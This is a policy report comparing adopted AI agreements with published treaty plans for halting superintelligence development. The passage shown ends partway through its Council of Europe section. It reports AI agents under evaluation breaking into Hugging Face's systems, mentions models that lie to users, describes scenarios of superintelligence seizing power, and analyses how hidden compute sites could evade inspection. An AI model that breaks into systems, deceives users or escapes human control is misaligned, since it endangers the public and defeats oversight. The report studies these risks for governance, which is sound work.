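# Adopted international AI instruments and the authority needed to secure an exit from AI risk

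## What an exit from AI risk means and which agreements exist

An exit from AI risk is a lasting condition in which people have ended or contained the danger that someone will build AI that humans cannot control. An exit plan is a published proposal for who should bring this about and how. Several of these plans give the task to an international authority. Since 2023, governments have agreed on a treaty about AI, a UN scientific panel and dialogue, a series of summit declarations and, in autumn 2026, a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents. Reading the texts, most of which are public, can largely settle whether these agreements provide any of the authority that the plans call for.

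### The danger

The central danger is loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines this as any case where people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The panel, 40 experts with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, was addressing an incident from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions (a goal that departs from what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it) and that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict severe loss of control,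 but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

Exit plans concern a much larger version of this failure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the reasoning behind one such plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how a modern AI system behaves. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the system would act in a situation unlike its training, so nobody can reliably give it a chosen goal. AI systems are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and once they can do AI research themselves, they might far exceed human ability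 within months or a few years. Such a system could permanently take power from humanity if it had goals of its own. Humans might then go extinct because the system acts to stop them from building competitors, or as a side effect of what it pursues.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that developers will not solve the problem in time. Scher and colleagues support it with general intuitions and with present-day failures, such as models that lie to their users. They acknowledge that they do not fully defend it.

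Misuse and war are also risks. Attackers may use AI for large cyberattacks or new biological weapons, and a state that sees its nuclear deterrent weakening may be tempted to strike first. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive these catastrophes, so they rank them below loss of control. They add that a halt to AI development would reduce these risks too, so a government might back a halt without believing in runaway AI. MIRI also warns in its *Summary* of the same plan that states that come to fear superintelligence may attack the facilities of whoever is building it, and it presents an agreement as the alternative.

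Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 offered no guarantee against catastrophic harm, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). Yet several panel members object to apocalyptic language. Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, and Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. Comparing plans with agreements does not require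 settling this dispute, because even a person who puts the danger at one in a hundred can ask whether anyone would have the authority to stop it.

### What would count as an exit

The condition has to last and cover everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the pause would hold until the next-closest developer caught up, perhaps a couple of years later. These are rough estimates from late 2025, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence. Whatever the exact figures, a pause that any outsider can overtake only delays the risk, though the delay may be useful.

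There are two ways to exit from AI risk. Researchers might learn to build superhuman AI that stays under human control, which would end the danger. If they don't, the danger would remain, but someone could contain it by monitoring those able to build superhuman AI and stopping them. MIRI proposes containment for as long as the research takes, potentially decades.

A fixed ceiling on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model) becomes less restrictive every year unless someone lowers it, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that within a few years the necessary resources could shrink so far that monitoring becomes impossible. If he is right, an exit needs somebody with a continuing mandate to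 revise the limits and act on them, not just a one-time promise by states. Even then, its durability depends on states remaining members. MIRI's draft lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice, and relies on the remaining members to make sure, during those months, that the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

### Who would secure it

Some plans rely on a leading state, which would race ahead, slow its opponents and use its advantage to keep the technology safe. Others rely on frontier companies agreeing among themselves on safeguards or a slower pace. Scher and colleagues see a collective action problem in the second approach, because a developer that fears the technology may still build it if it expects a rival to do so otherwise. They cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would continue without him. Company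 agreements also do not cover developers that decline to join.

The remaining plans assign the task to an international body. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It takes principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it noted that few people had tried to draft anything concrete. MIRI's November 2025 text is far more detailed. Miotti's version starts with an American ban on superintelligence, followed by an agreement whose members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

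A plan is international if its authority comes from an agreement between states. It does not have to involve the United Nations or give each state one vote. MIRI's plan, for example, would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, with a technical body beneath it, and let other countries join later. Only international plans can be used to judge the agreements that states have made, because a plan that relies on an American lead, or on the restraint of a few companies, could succeed or fail whatever a treaty contains. Together, the international plans require seven powers, ranging from binding limits on development to decisions that no single state can block.

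It would not be surprising if existing agreements fell well short of this, since Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist. It is more informative to examine which powers are missing and whether anyone ever asked for them.

### Treaties, resolutions and declarations

An instrument here means any text or body that states have formally agreed on, whether or not it binds them. Instruments differ legally, and these differences matter a good deal.

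A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law, and it becomes binding in stages. Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes the wording. A state then signs to show that it intends to join. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it takes on the treaty's own obligations only when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has agreed. Ratification does not take full effect until the treaty enters into force, under conditions set out in its text.

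The only AI treaty on the list below comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It is a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to national law or later protocols. The organisation adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. The first ten signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Eunews, 2024). Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026.

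According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from the organisation's member states. The European Union has ratified but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them members. After a waiting period, the convention would then enter into force; if the fifth ratification came on 10 January, for example, it would do so on 1 May. The Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. That fairly describes its form, but it does not yet bind anyone, more than two years after it opened for signature.

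A General Assembly resolution is a decision by the member states of the United Nations, but it is normally only a recommendation to them. The Security Council can issue binding orders, subject to the veto of its five permanent members. The General Assembly can still create UN bodies and give them tasks. It established the scientific panel this way, through resolution 79/325, and no state had to ratify anything. This procedure is easy, but it limits the panel to a narrow mandate. *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

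Political declarations have even less legal weight. A government that ignores a declaration its leader signed loses some reputation but breaks no law. In 2026, the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a declaration on the most capable AI models of their time, known as frontier models. It has 22 signatories. It is not binding regulation and establishes no agency, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

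Governments can also reach bilateral arrangements, which may be treaties or something far looser. The public has had to rely on each side's announcements about the arrangement between the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The Straits Times noted in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the Chinese foreign ministry called the same dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue".

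In all these forms, a duty is distinct from the power to enforce it. A duty is something a party must do or refrain from doing, while a power to enforce it is something a named person or body may do when the party fails. MIRI's draft puts both into one article. Each signatory has a duty not to carry out, or permit on its territory, any training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and the technical body may pause a smaller, monitored training run if its findings alarm it. The duty would still be legally binding without the power to pause. But when a government breaks a duty that nobody can enforce, the other parties can only protest, retaliate or go to a court that both sides have accepted, all after the breach. Those remedies may be enough for a tariff dispute, but they are poorly suited to a danger whose worst outcome nobody could reverse.

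### The instruments in order of date

- **November 2023:** Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit, in the United Kingdom.
- **17 May 2024:** Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since 5 September 2024.
- **May 2024:** Seoul Declaration, from the second summit.
- **February 2025:** Paris summit statement.
- **26 August 2025:** General Assembly resolution 79/325, on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
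- **February 2026:** New Delhi summit declaration.
- **6–7 July 2026:** first meeting of the Global Dialogue in Geneva, on the dates that the UN gave at a briefing the week before.
- **21 September 2026:** *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland and Norway launched.
- **September 2026:** United States–China AI dialogue and incident channel, from the summit in Washington.
- **November 2026:** United States–China understanding on human involvement in military decisions, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

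### How to tell what is missing, and why

Finding out what an instrument allows anyone to do requires checking its clauses for who may demand information, enter a building, refuse permission or impose a penalty, and against whom. Preambles count for little here, because a statement that states recognise the importance of oversight does not give an inspector the right to enter a data centre. The next source is the negotiating record, which includes earlier drafts, delegations' proposals, explanatory reports and governments' statements on adoption. Comparing this record with the final text shows which provisions were proposed and then removed.

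A power may be missing from an instrument for one of three reasons. States *rejected* it if a draft or formal proposal contained it and the final text does not. This is the best evidence of a deliberate choice, especially where the record shows who objected. A power was *never proposed* if no delegation put it forward. This is harder to interpret, because the documents look the same whether negotiators never thought of an idea or knew it was hopeless. Finally, a power may lie *outside the instrument's purpose*. For example, a scientific panel cannot halt a training run, but that is little evidence of its founders' views on halting one.

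The last category can excuse too much, because states choose an instrument's purpose as well as its clauses. A government that wants no inspections may find it easier to argue for a modest mandate at the start than to fight over inspections later. Where states disputed the purpose, the record of that dispute should count as evidence of rejection.

Diplomatic records are also incomplete. Delegations drop many ideas in conversation before anyone writes them down, so "never proposed" can only mean that no known document contains the proposal. Even the first step, reading the text, is difficult with the United States and China, because each government has given its own account of what the leaders agreed.

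## The powers that published plans would give an international authority

Three published plans set out the powers an international authority would need. The most detailed is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 (the 2025 draft), which has fifteen articles and notes on the reasons for each. Andrea Miotti wrote a much shorter treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (the 2023 draft), while at the AI company Conjecture. In 2024 his campaign group, ControlAI, published *A Narrow Path*, a set of policies for governments rather than a treaty text.

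Miotti contributed to two of these plans, and all three assume that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. Their points of agreement show what people with that view consider necessary. Others would accept less. For example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals since 2023, recommends a conditional treaty under which development above a compute threshold would need oversight.

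### Where the plans differ

All three plans would keep anyone from building superintelligence for a long time, but they start differently. The 2025 draft begins with the United States and China. The 2023 draft would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it, so it could take effect without the United States or China. *A Narrow Path* starts with national measures. In Phase 0, countries would immediately adopt laws and create institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, international institutions would keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or rogue developers.

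The plans also disagree about whether an international laboratory should continue the research. Under the 2023 draft, one agency would enforce the treaty and study highly powerful AI systems to learn how to control them. It could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. *A Narrow Path* also proposes an international research body, called GUARD. A reader on the forum LessWrong summed up the idea as a single great AI project with a ban on competitors.

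The 2025 draft has no such laboratory. Its technical body would test models that others had trained and develop better ways of monitoring chips. A jointly monitored development project appears only at the end, among the conditions governments might set for lifting the restrictions.

A joint laboratory would give the authority its own experts, and it might persuade states to join if they expected a share of the results. But if the laboratory worked above the compute cap, it would run the risk the cap is meant to prevent, because international ownership does not make an uncontrollable system safer. The 2023 draft also lets the agency judge its own readiness for this work, which is awkward because the agency forbids everyone else to attempt it. The 2025 draft is more cautious here, though it leaves open who would do the research that eventually makes the halt unnecessary.

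### The seven powers

This section groups the clauses of the two treaty drafts into seven powers, though other groupings are possible. The 2025 draft also contains duties that support several powers at once, such as asylum for whistleblowers.

| Power | Scher and colleagues | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limits on development | Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and on some research | Ban on systems above 10²⁴ FLOP |
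| Registration and monitoring of computing hardware | Every cluster above the capacity of 16 H100 chips | States report large concentrations themselves |
| Inspection | Continuous at declared sites, at short notice at suspected ones | Left to later negotiation |
| Approval before training | International approval above 10²² FLOP | National regulation above 10²¹ FLOP |
| Orders to halt | Technical body may pause training | Each state prepares its own halts |
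| Penalties that also reach non-members | Chip embargo, sanctions, force as a last resort | None |
| Decisions that no single state can block | Only the United States and China can block them | No voting rules |

### Binding limits on development

Without a binding limit, there is nothing to verify and developers keep racing. The 2025 draft caps any training run at 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, which means further training of an existing model, at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main cap and had released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those copies, but a government can forbid people to modify them heavily. The draft requires no permission for training below 10²² FLOP and lets companies keep running their existing models.

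Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities rather than the computing used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They also don't know at what scale training becomes dangerous, so they set the cap low, at 10²⁴ FLOP. That is slightly below models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The choice is open to dispute, and a worked example in the essay Keep the Future Human uses a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher.

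The 2023 draft uses the same 10²⁴ figure for a much broader ban on developing, possessing or using systems above the cap, for civilian or military purposes. Read literally, it would outlaw models that millions of people already use. That would make it far harder to adopt than the 2025 draft, which accepts the risk from existing models.

A cap on computing does not stop progress in methods, so the 2025 draft limits research as well. Its restrictions cover:

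- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training over many sites, or otherwise evade the caps;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

A division of the technical body would classify this research as either controlled, which governments monitor, or banned, which they must prevent. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities. The 2023 draft sets no limits on research. Its members would be expected to meet every year and lower the caps as algorithms improve.

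### Registration and monitoring of computing hardware

A government can more easily deny a training run than hide the thousands of specialised chips that a frontier run needs. The 2025 draft measures these chips against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It requires any group of connected or co-located chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that the government has declared.

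Each member has 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of their location, type and quantity, and must update it at least every 90 days. It must announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for the technical body to approve it. Private owners keep their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

The technical body would monitor new chips from manufacture to installation, and any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies: Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one indispensable type of machine. They acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain.

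At the data centre, the technical body could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If it still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, which places the burden of proof on the owner. The necessary monitoring technology may not be ready.

Without a register, a cap covers only the sites that governments choose to reveal. Scher and colleagues reject a register limited to new chips, even though it would be easier and new chips will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The 2023 draft only calls for governments to report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, and gives no figure for what counts as large.

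### Inspection

Inspections let others check what a government has declared in its register. The 2025 draft places declared clusters under continuous on-site verification. Any member may also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the executive council agrees, the government concerned has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from a member state may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave it.

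Several conditions protect the inspected country. Both it and the country that requested the inspection must approve the individual inspectors, and it need not accept more than 20 such visits a year unless the council changes the number. Military and intelligence data centres may have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. The agreement still covers these sites, which matters because a secret state project would most likely be in one.

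If inspectors had no right of entry, intelligence services might identify a suspicious building but would struggle to tell what its chips were computing. The United States and China would then each assume that the other was cheating. The 2023 draft does not grant a right of entry. Its members would recognise that independent evaluators need a way to investigate inside their borders, and would promise to negotiate one in good faith.

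### Approval before training and orders to halt

Under the 2025 draft, a government must report every planned training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it begins, and provide all the code, access to all the data and an estimate of the computing involved. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must then approve the run in writing. They check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list, because an unfamiliar technique may be a sign of banned research.

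An authority would require approval in advance because a finished model is much harder to control than a planned one. Thieves can copy it, and if it is dangerous merely to run, the authority must also police everyone who runs it. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive measures than policing training. The 2023 draft requires a developer training a model with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP to show that it follows suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. But each government sets and applies these rules itself, so these runs can begin without an international body's approval.

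Approval is based on what the developer and the inspectors expect from a training run, but the results can differ. The technical body in the 2025 draft can therefore demand copies of a model during training and pause either a single run or a whole class of runs. A member that discovers a run above the limits on its own territory must stop it and needs the technical body's approval to resume. Without a power to halt runs, an inspector who found a dangerous one could only report it while it continued.

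The 2023 draft gives no one the right to issue such an order. Instead, each government must prepare emergency plans for stopping a run or withdrawing a model from its users, and must test them regularly. Those drills would be useful, but they don't help when the government itself wants the run to continue. *A Narrow Path* would have the computing provider or the developer shut down a model in an emergency. In a comment on the plan's announcement, one reader objected that these companies might hesitate because a shutdown would cost them a lot, and suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown. The reader then noticed that the plan's proposed on-chip controls might eventually make this possible.

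### Penalties that also reach non-members

A state could avoid every duty described so far by staying out of the agreement. A treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons even though a few states ignored it. Scher and colleagues do not think slowing the spread of superintelligence would be enough, because they believe a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone.

The first penalty in the 2025 draft is that members refuse by default to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Members may buy and use supervised chips, so the embargo also gives countries a reason to join. If a member breaks the rules, the council can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Governments must also punish their own researchers and companies for restricted work.

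Any member may also take what the draft calls protective actions against another member or a non-member when there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, they are a last resort after measures such as sanctions. They must be proportionate, and the acting state must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. It may not use them to annex territory or change a regime.

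This part of the draft goes furthest beyond what a treaty can settle, though the embargo has a much stronger legal basis than the strikes. Members can stop selling their own chips without anyone's permission, and they can agree among themselves not to retaliate. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, and an outsider whose data centre was bombed would see the strike as an act of war. The draft bases such strikes on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and lawyers dispute whether it allows force before one occurs.

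The 2023 draft has no penalties and no clause against supplying chips to non-members. Members would report suspected development to the UN Security Council, investigate credible threats and settle disputes among themselves peacefully.

### Decisions that no single state can block

A state that can block a decision can protect its own project or an ally's. In the 2025 draft, ordinary members cannot block anything. The executive council, initially the United States and China, sets policy, chooses the head of the technical body and amends the agreement. Other members can only recommend amendments, and the council's amendments take effect without their consent.

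The two council members, by contrast, can block nearly everything. The council acts by consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the technical body. If the members disagree about a training run at a declared site, it does not start, because both inspectors have to approve it. If they disagree about a challenge inspection, it does not take place either, which can help a member conceal an undeclared site. No clause requires a member to abstain when its own territory is under suspicion. In an emergency, the head of the technical body may tighten a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

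Scher and colleagues accept the vetoes because neither the United States nor China would join without them. Their plan ultimately relies on each superpower to check the other, through two safeguards that need no vote. Each country runs an independent verification effort, with access to everything the technical body learns, and each may take protective actions without asking the council first.

The 2023 draft leaves the agency's structure and voting to later talks, and a veto can stop the Security Council from acting on the reports it receives. The 2025 draft reduces the number of countries that can block action on their own to two. Neither draft fully provides this power. It is on the list because the danger could come from any country, so a plan is incomplete if one country can stop the authority from acting.

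### How fast a hidden site could reach the cap

The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number that the chips complete each second. Suppose a hidden site has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

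Scher and colleagues get 11.7 days for the same number of chips because they assume 50% utilization and less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. Their estimates for other sizes appear below, with their view of how hard each would be to find.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% use | Time according to Scher and colleagues | Difficulty of finding the site |
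|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 11.7 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Hard below this size |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Hard |

Hidden sites of around 1,000 chips would be the hardest for an authority to deal with. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost roughly $31 million, which a state or a mid-sized company could easily afford. They would draw about 700 kilowatts before cooling, as much as a thousand American homes, and that is too little to stand out on an electricity grid. Satellites help only somewhat at this size, so the search would depend on sales records, interviews and informants. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even at the lower estimate, 1% of those chips would be enough for a site of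 this size.

An inspectorate would have to work at a similar speed. A site of 1,000 chips could reach the cap three times between two quarterly updates of the register. If somebody notices the site halfway through its first run, about two weeks remain before it reaches the cap. The accused government has five days to explain itself and, once the council has approved an inspection, another 24 hours to let inspectors in. That would be fast enough if the council decided within a week, but the draft sets no deadline for its decision.

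With 10,000 chips, the run would finish before the five days allowed for an explanation had passed. A complaints procedure can't catch such a site in time, so monitors have to be in place from the start. Under the schedule in an appendix to the 2025 draft, authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. Each deadline is close to the time a cluster of that size would need to reach the cap.

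Crossing the cap would not in itself be a catastrophe, since a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be no larger than some that anyone can already download. The hidden site of 1,000 chips would need about ten months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that about 30 models had exceeded by 2025, according to MIRI. This gives inspectors some margin for error as long as algorithms don't improve. A cap of 10²⁷ would make their work much easier, because the same site would need 79 years to reach it. But it would also let everyone legally build far more powerful models, and it would be too high if the danger begins below 10²⁷.

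### Objections to the plans

#### Better algorithms erode any cap

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the hidden site above, which would need 29 days to train its model today, could train an equally capable one in about ten days a year from now, and in about three days a year after that. Progress can also come in jumps, as when a single advance, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven.

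A reader of *A Narrow Path* thought the plan's main weakness was that regulating and monitoring large data centres does little to block better algorithms. The 2025 draft lets its technical body lower the caps and the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, but this would work only for a short time. After three years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, the equivalent of the 16-chip limit would be less than one chip, and the authority would have to monitor individual computers. Scher and colleagues regard that as undesirable even if it were possible. Their answer is the ban on research, without which the plan would fail.

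#### A ban on research is hard to enforce

Research is harder to monitor than chips because it can be done by a few people with little equipment, but Scher and colleagues argue that few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could track where these people work, interview them, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Most researchers also want a legal career, so ending funding and publication would stop a good deal of research without policing.

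This is a fair reply for research as large companies do it today. It is weaker for a small group pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues concede might escape notice. It also doesn't help much against a government that breaks the ban itself, because the draft lets a researcher's own government oversee the interviews, and few people would report a secret state project with an official in the room. To learn of such projects, the plan depends on people who leave the country and report them, so it offers whistleblowers and their families asylum.

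*A Narrow Path* faced a related problem over its rule that no AI may improve another AI. One reader thought the rule would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the rule covered only "found systems", meaning systems produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software written by people. Another reader asked whether that definition would still cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. It seems that it would, since developers produce these systems through such optimisation. A narrower rule would be easier to accept but would leave open more of the routes that the plan is meant to close.

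#### The authority could abuse its powers

An authority that knows where every large group of chips is and keeps track of researchers would be very useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues admit this, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. They suggest shared control between states, narrow mandates and openness as safeguards, and point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research.

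The comparison holds only for someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. A reader who thinks it is a century away would see new surveillance now in return for protection against a remote danger. The safeguards also constrain the United States and China least. The council reviews every protective action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. Smaller members would have accepted inspections and given up their right to retaliate, under rules that those two governments can change without them.

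#### A shorter or later halt might be enough

A halt of several decades would forgo large benefits, and some people would rather not impose one until AI is visibly dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that the longer governments wait, the more chips there will be to find. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last longer because nobody knows how long the research will take, and governments can end a long halt early. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher contrasted a long halt with plans to race ahead of China, which he thought would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

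Another proposal is to pause briefly and let AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues say this might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. But they think it unlikely that the early systems would be trustworthy, or that people could get honest work out of systems they could not trust. The plan needs one or the other.

Other critics could say that the 2025 draft is too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. A country that broke away could start training at once, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if everyone had dismantled their chips and chip factories. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on inspection and the threat of force to make up for the added risk. Their plan therefore depends more on how quickly inspectors act, and on whether two rival governments are willing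 to back them, than on any figure in the text.

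## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in its 46 member states, and it wrote its AI treaty for the same purpose. In 2022 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, told a new negotiating body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), to draft a binding convention of general principles that would also be "conducive to innovation". According to the explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters were concerned with activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and did not intend to regulate AI technology as such.

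None of the 36 articles in the convention's final text (Council of Europe, 2024, Treaty Series No. 225) mentions frontier models, training compute or loss of control. A general duty could still cover a dangerous training run, depending on the details of the duty and the treaty's scope.

### What the parties must do

Each party must "adopt or maintain" laws or other measures that put the convention into effect. According to the explanatory report, the word "maintain" lets a government comply by applying laws it already has. The convention requires parties to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI, and creates no new rights. These obligations apply throughout a system's lifecycle, from design to retirement, and parties must take stricter measures where harm is more likely or more severe.

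Under the convention's two general duties, parties must keep AI activities consistent with their human rights obligations and try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, such as independent courts. Parties must also follow seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Each party applies these principles in a way that suits its own legal system.

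The rules on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to refuse someone a benefit. If the system significantly affects that person's human rights, the party must ensure that the person can learn enough to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. Parties must also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

The explanatory report comes closest to addressing loss of control in a comment on these safeguards. It says that human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system responds to its operator and has built-in limits that it cannot override. But the comment is about systems that make or inform decisions about people's rights, and the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

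### Risk assessment and the moratorium clause

Under Article 16, each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must consider a system's intended use, continue throughout its lifecycle, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must require tests before a system's first use and after significant changes. A government may sort systems into risk categories itself or leave the assessment to whoever develops or runs them. The Council of Europe has developed a method for such assessments, called HUDERIA. Its use is voluntary, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute.

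Article 16 also contains the treaty's only reference to a ban. Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party also decides whether a ban is the right response. For example, a government could examine facial recognition in public places, conclude that its privacy law was sufficient, and so fulfil the duty without banning it.

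The clause covers uses of AI, so it does not require anyone to consider a moratorium on development. The drafters also advised governments to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, to look for milder measures first, and to review any ban so that they could lift it. By contrast, the ban in the 2023 draft treaty would stay in place until there was compelling evidence of safety.

### How the parties would check on one another

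Once the treaty is in force, representatives of the parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. They may discuss problems, exchange information, interpret the text and propose changes to it. Meetings have no fixed schedule. The Council of Europe's Secretary General calls one when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for it. The Conference can make recommendations, which the parties should consider in good faith but do not have to follow.

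Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors. The reports need not list data centres, chips or planned training runs, and the treaty gives the Conference no right to demand documents, question a company or visit a site.

The convention leaves supervision to national bodies. Each party must have at least one that is independent and has the powers it needs to oversee compliance. According to the explanatory report, this body may sit inside a government department as long as it can work independently. It could be effective against a careless company, but would be less useful if the government itself wanted a dangerous project to continue. Exit plans assign that case to foreign inspectors.

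If two parties disagree about the treaty, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. If both agree, they may ask the Conference for help, but its advice is not binding. The treaty does not require them to go to court or arbitration, so a party accused of a breach can refuse any procedure that might end in a decision against it.

Hoxtell expects national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, to use the convention when they apply existing human rights law to AI. That could help people whom an AI system has treated unfairly, but a court case is probably too slow to stop a training run that may last a few weeks.

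### Which activities the treaty covers

#### Public authorities and companies

Article 3 requires parties to apply the convention to public authorities at every level of government and to private companies that act on their behalf, such as a company that runs a benefits system for a city.

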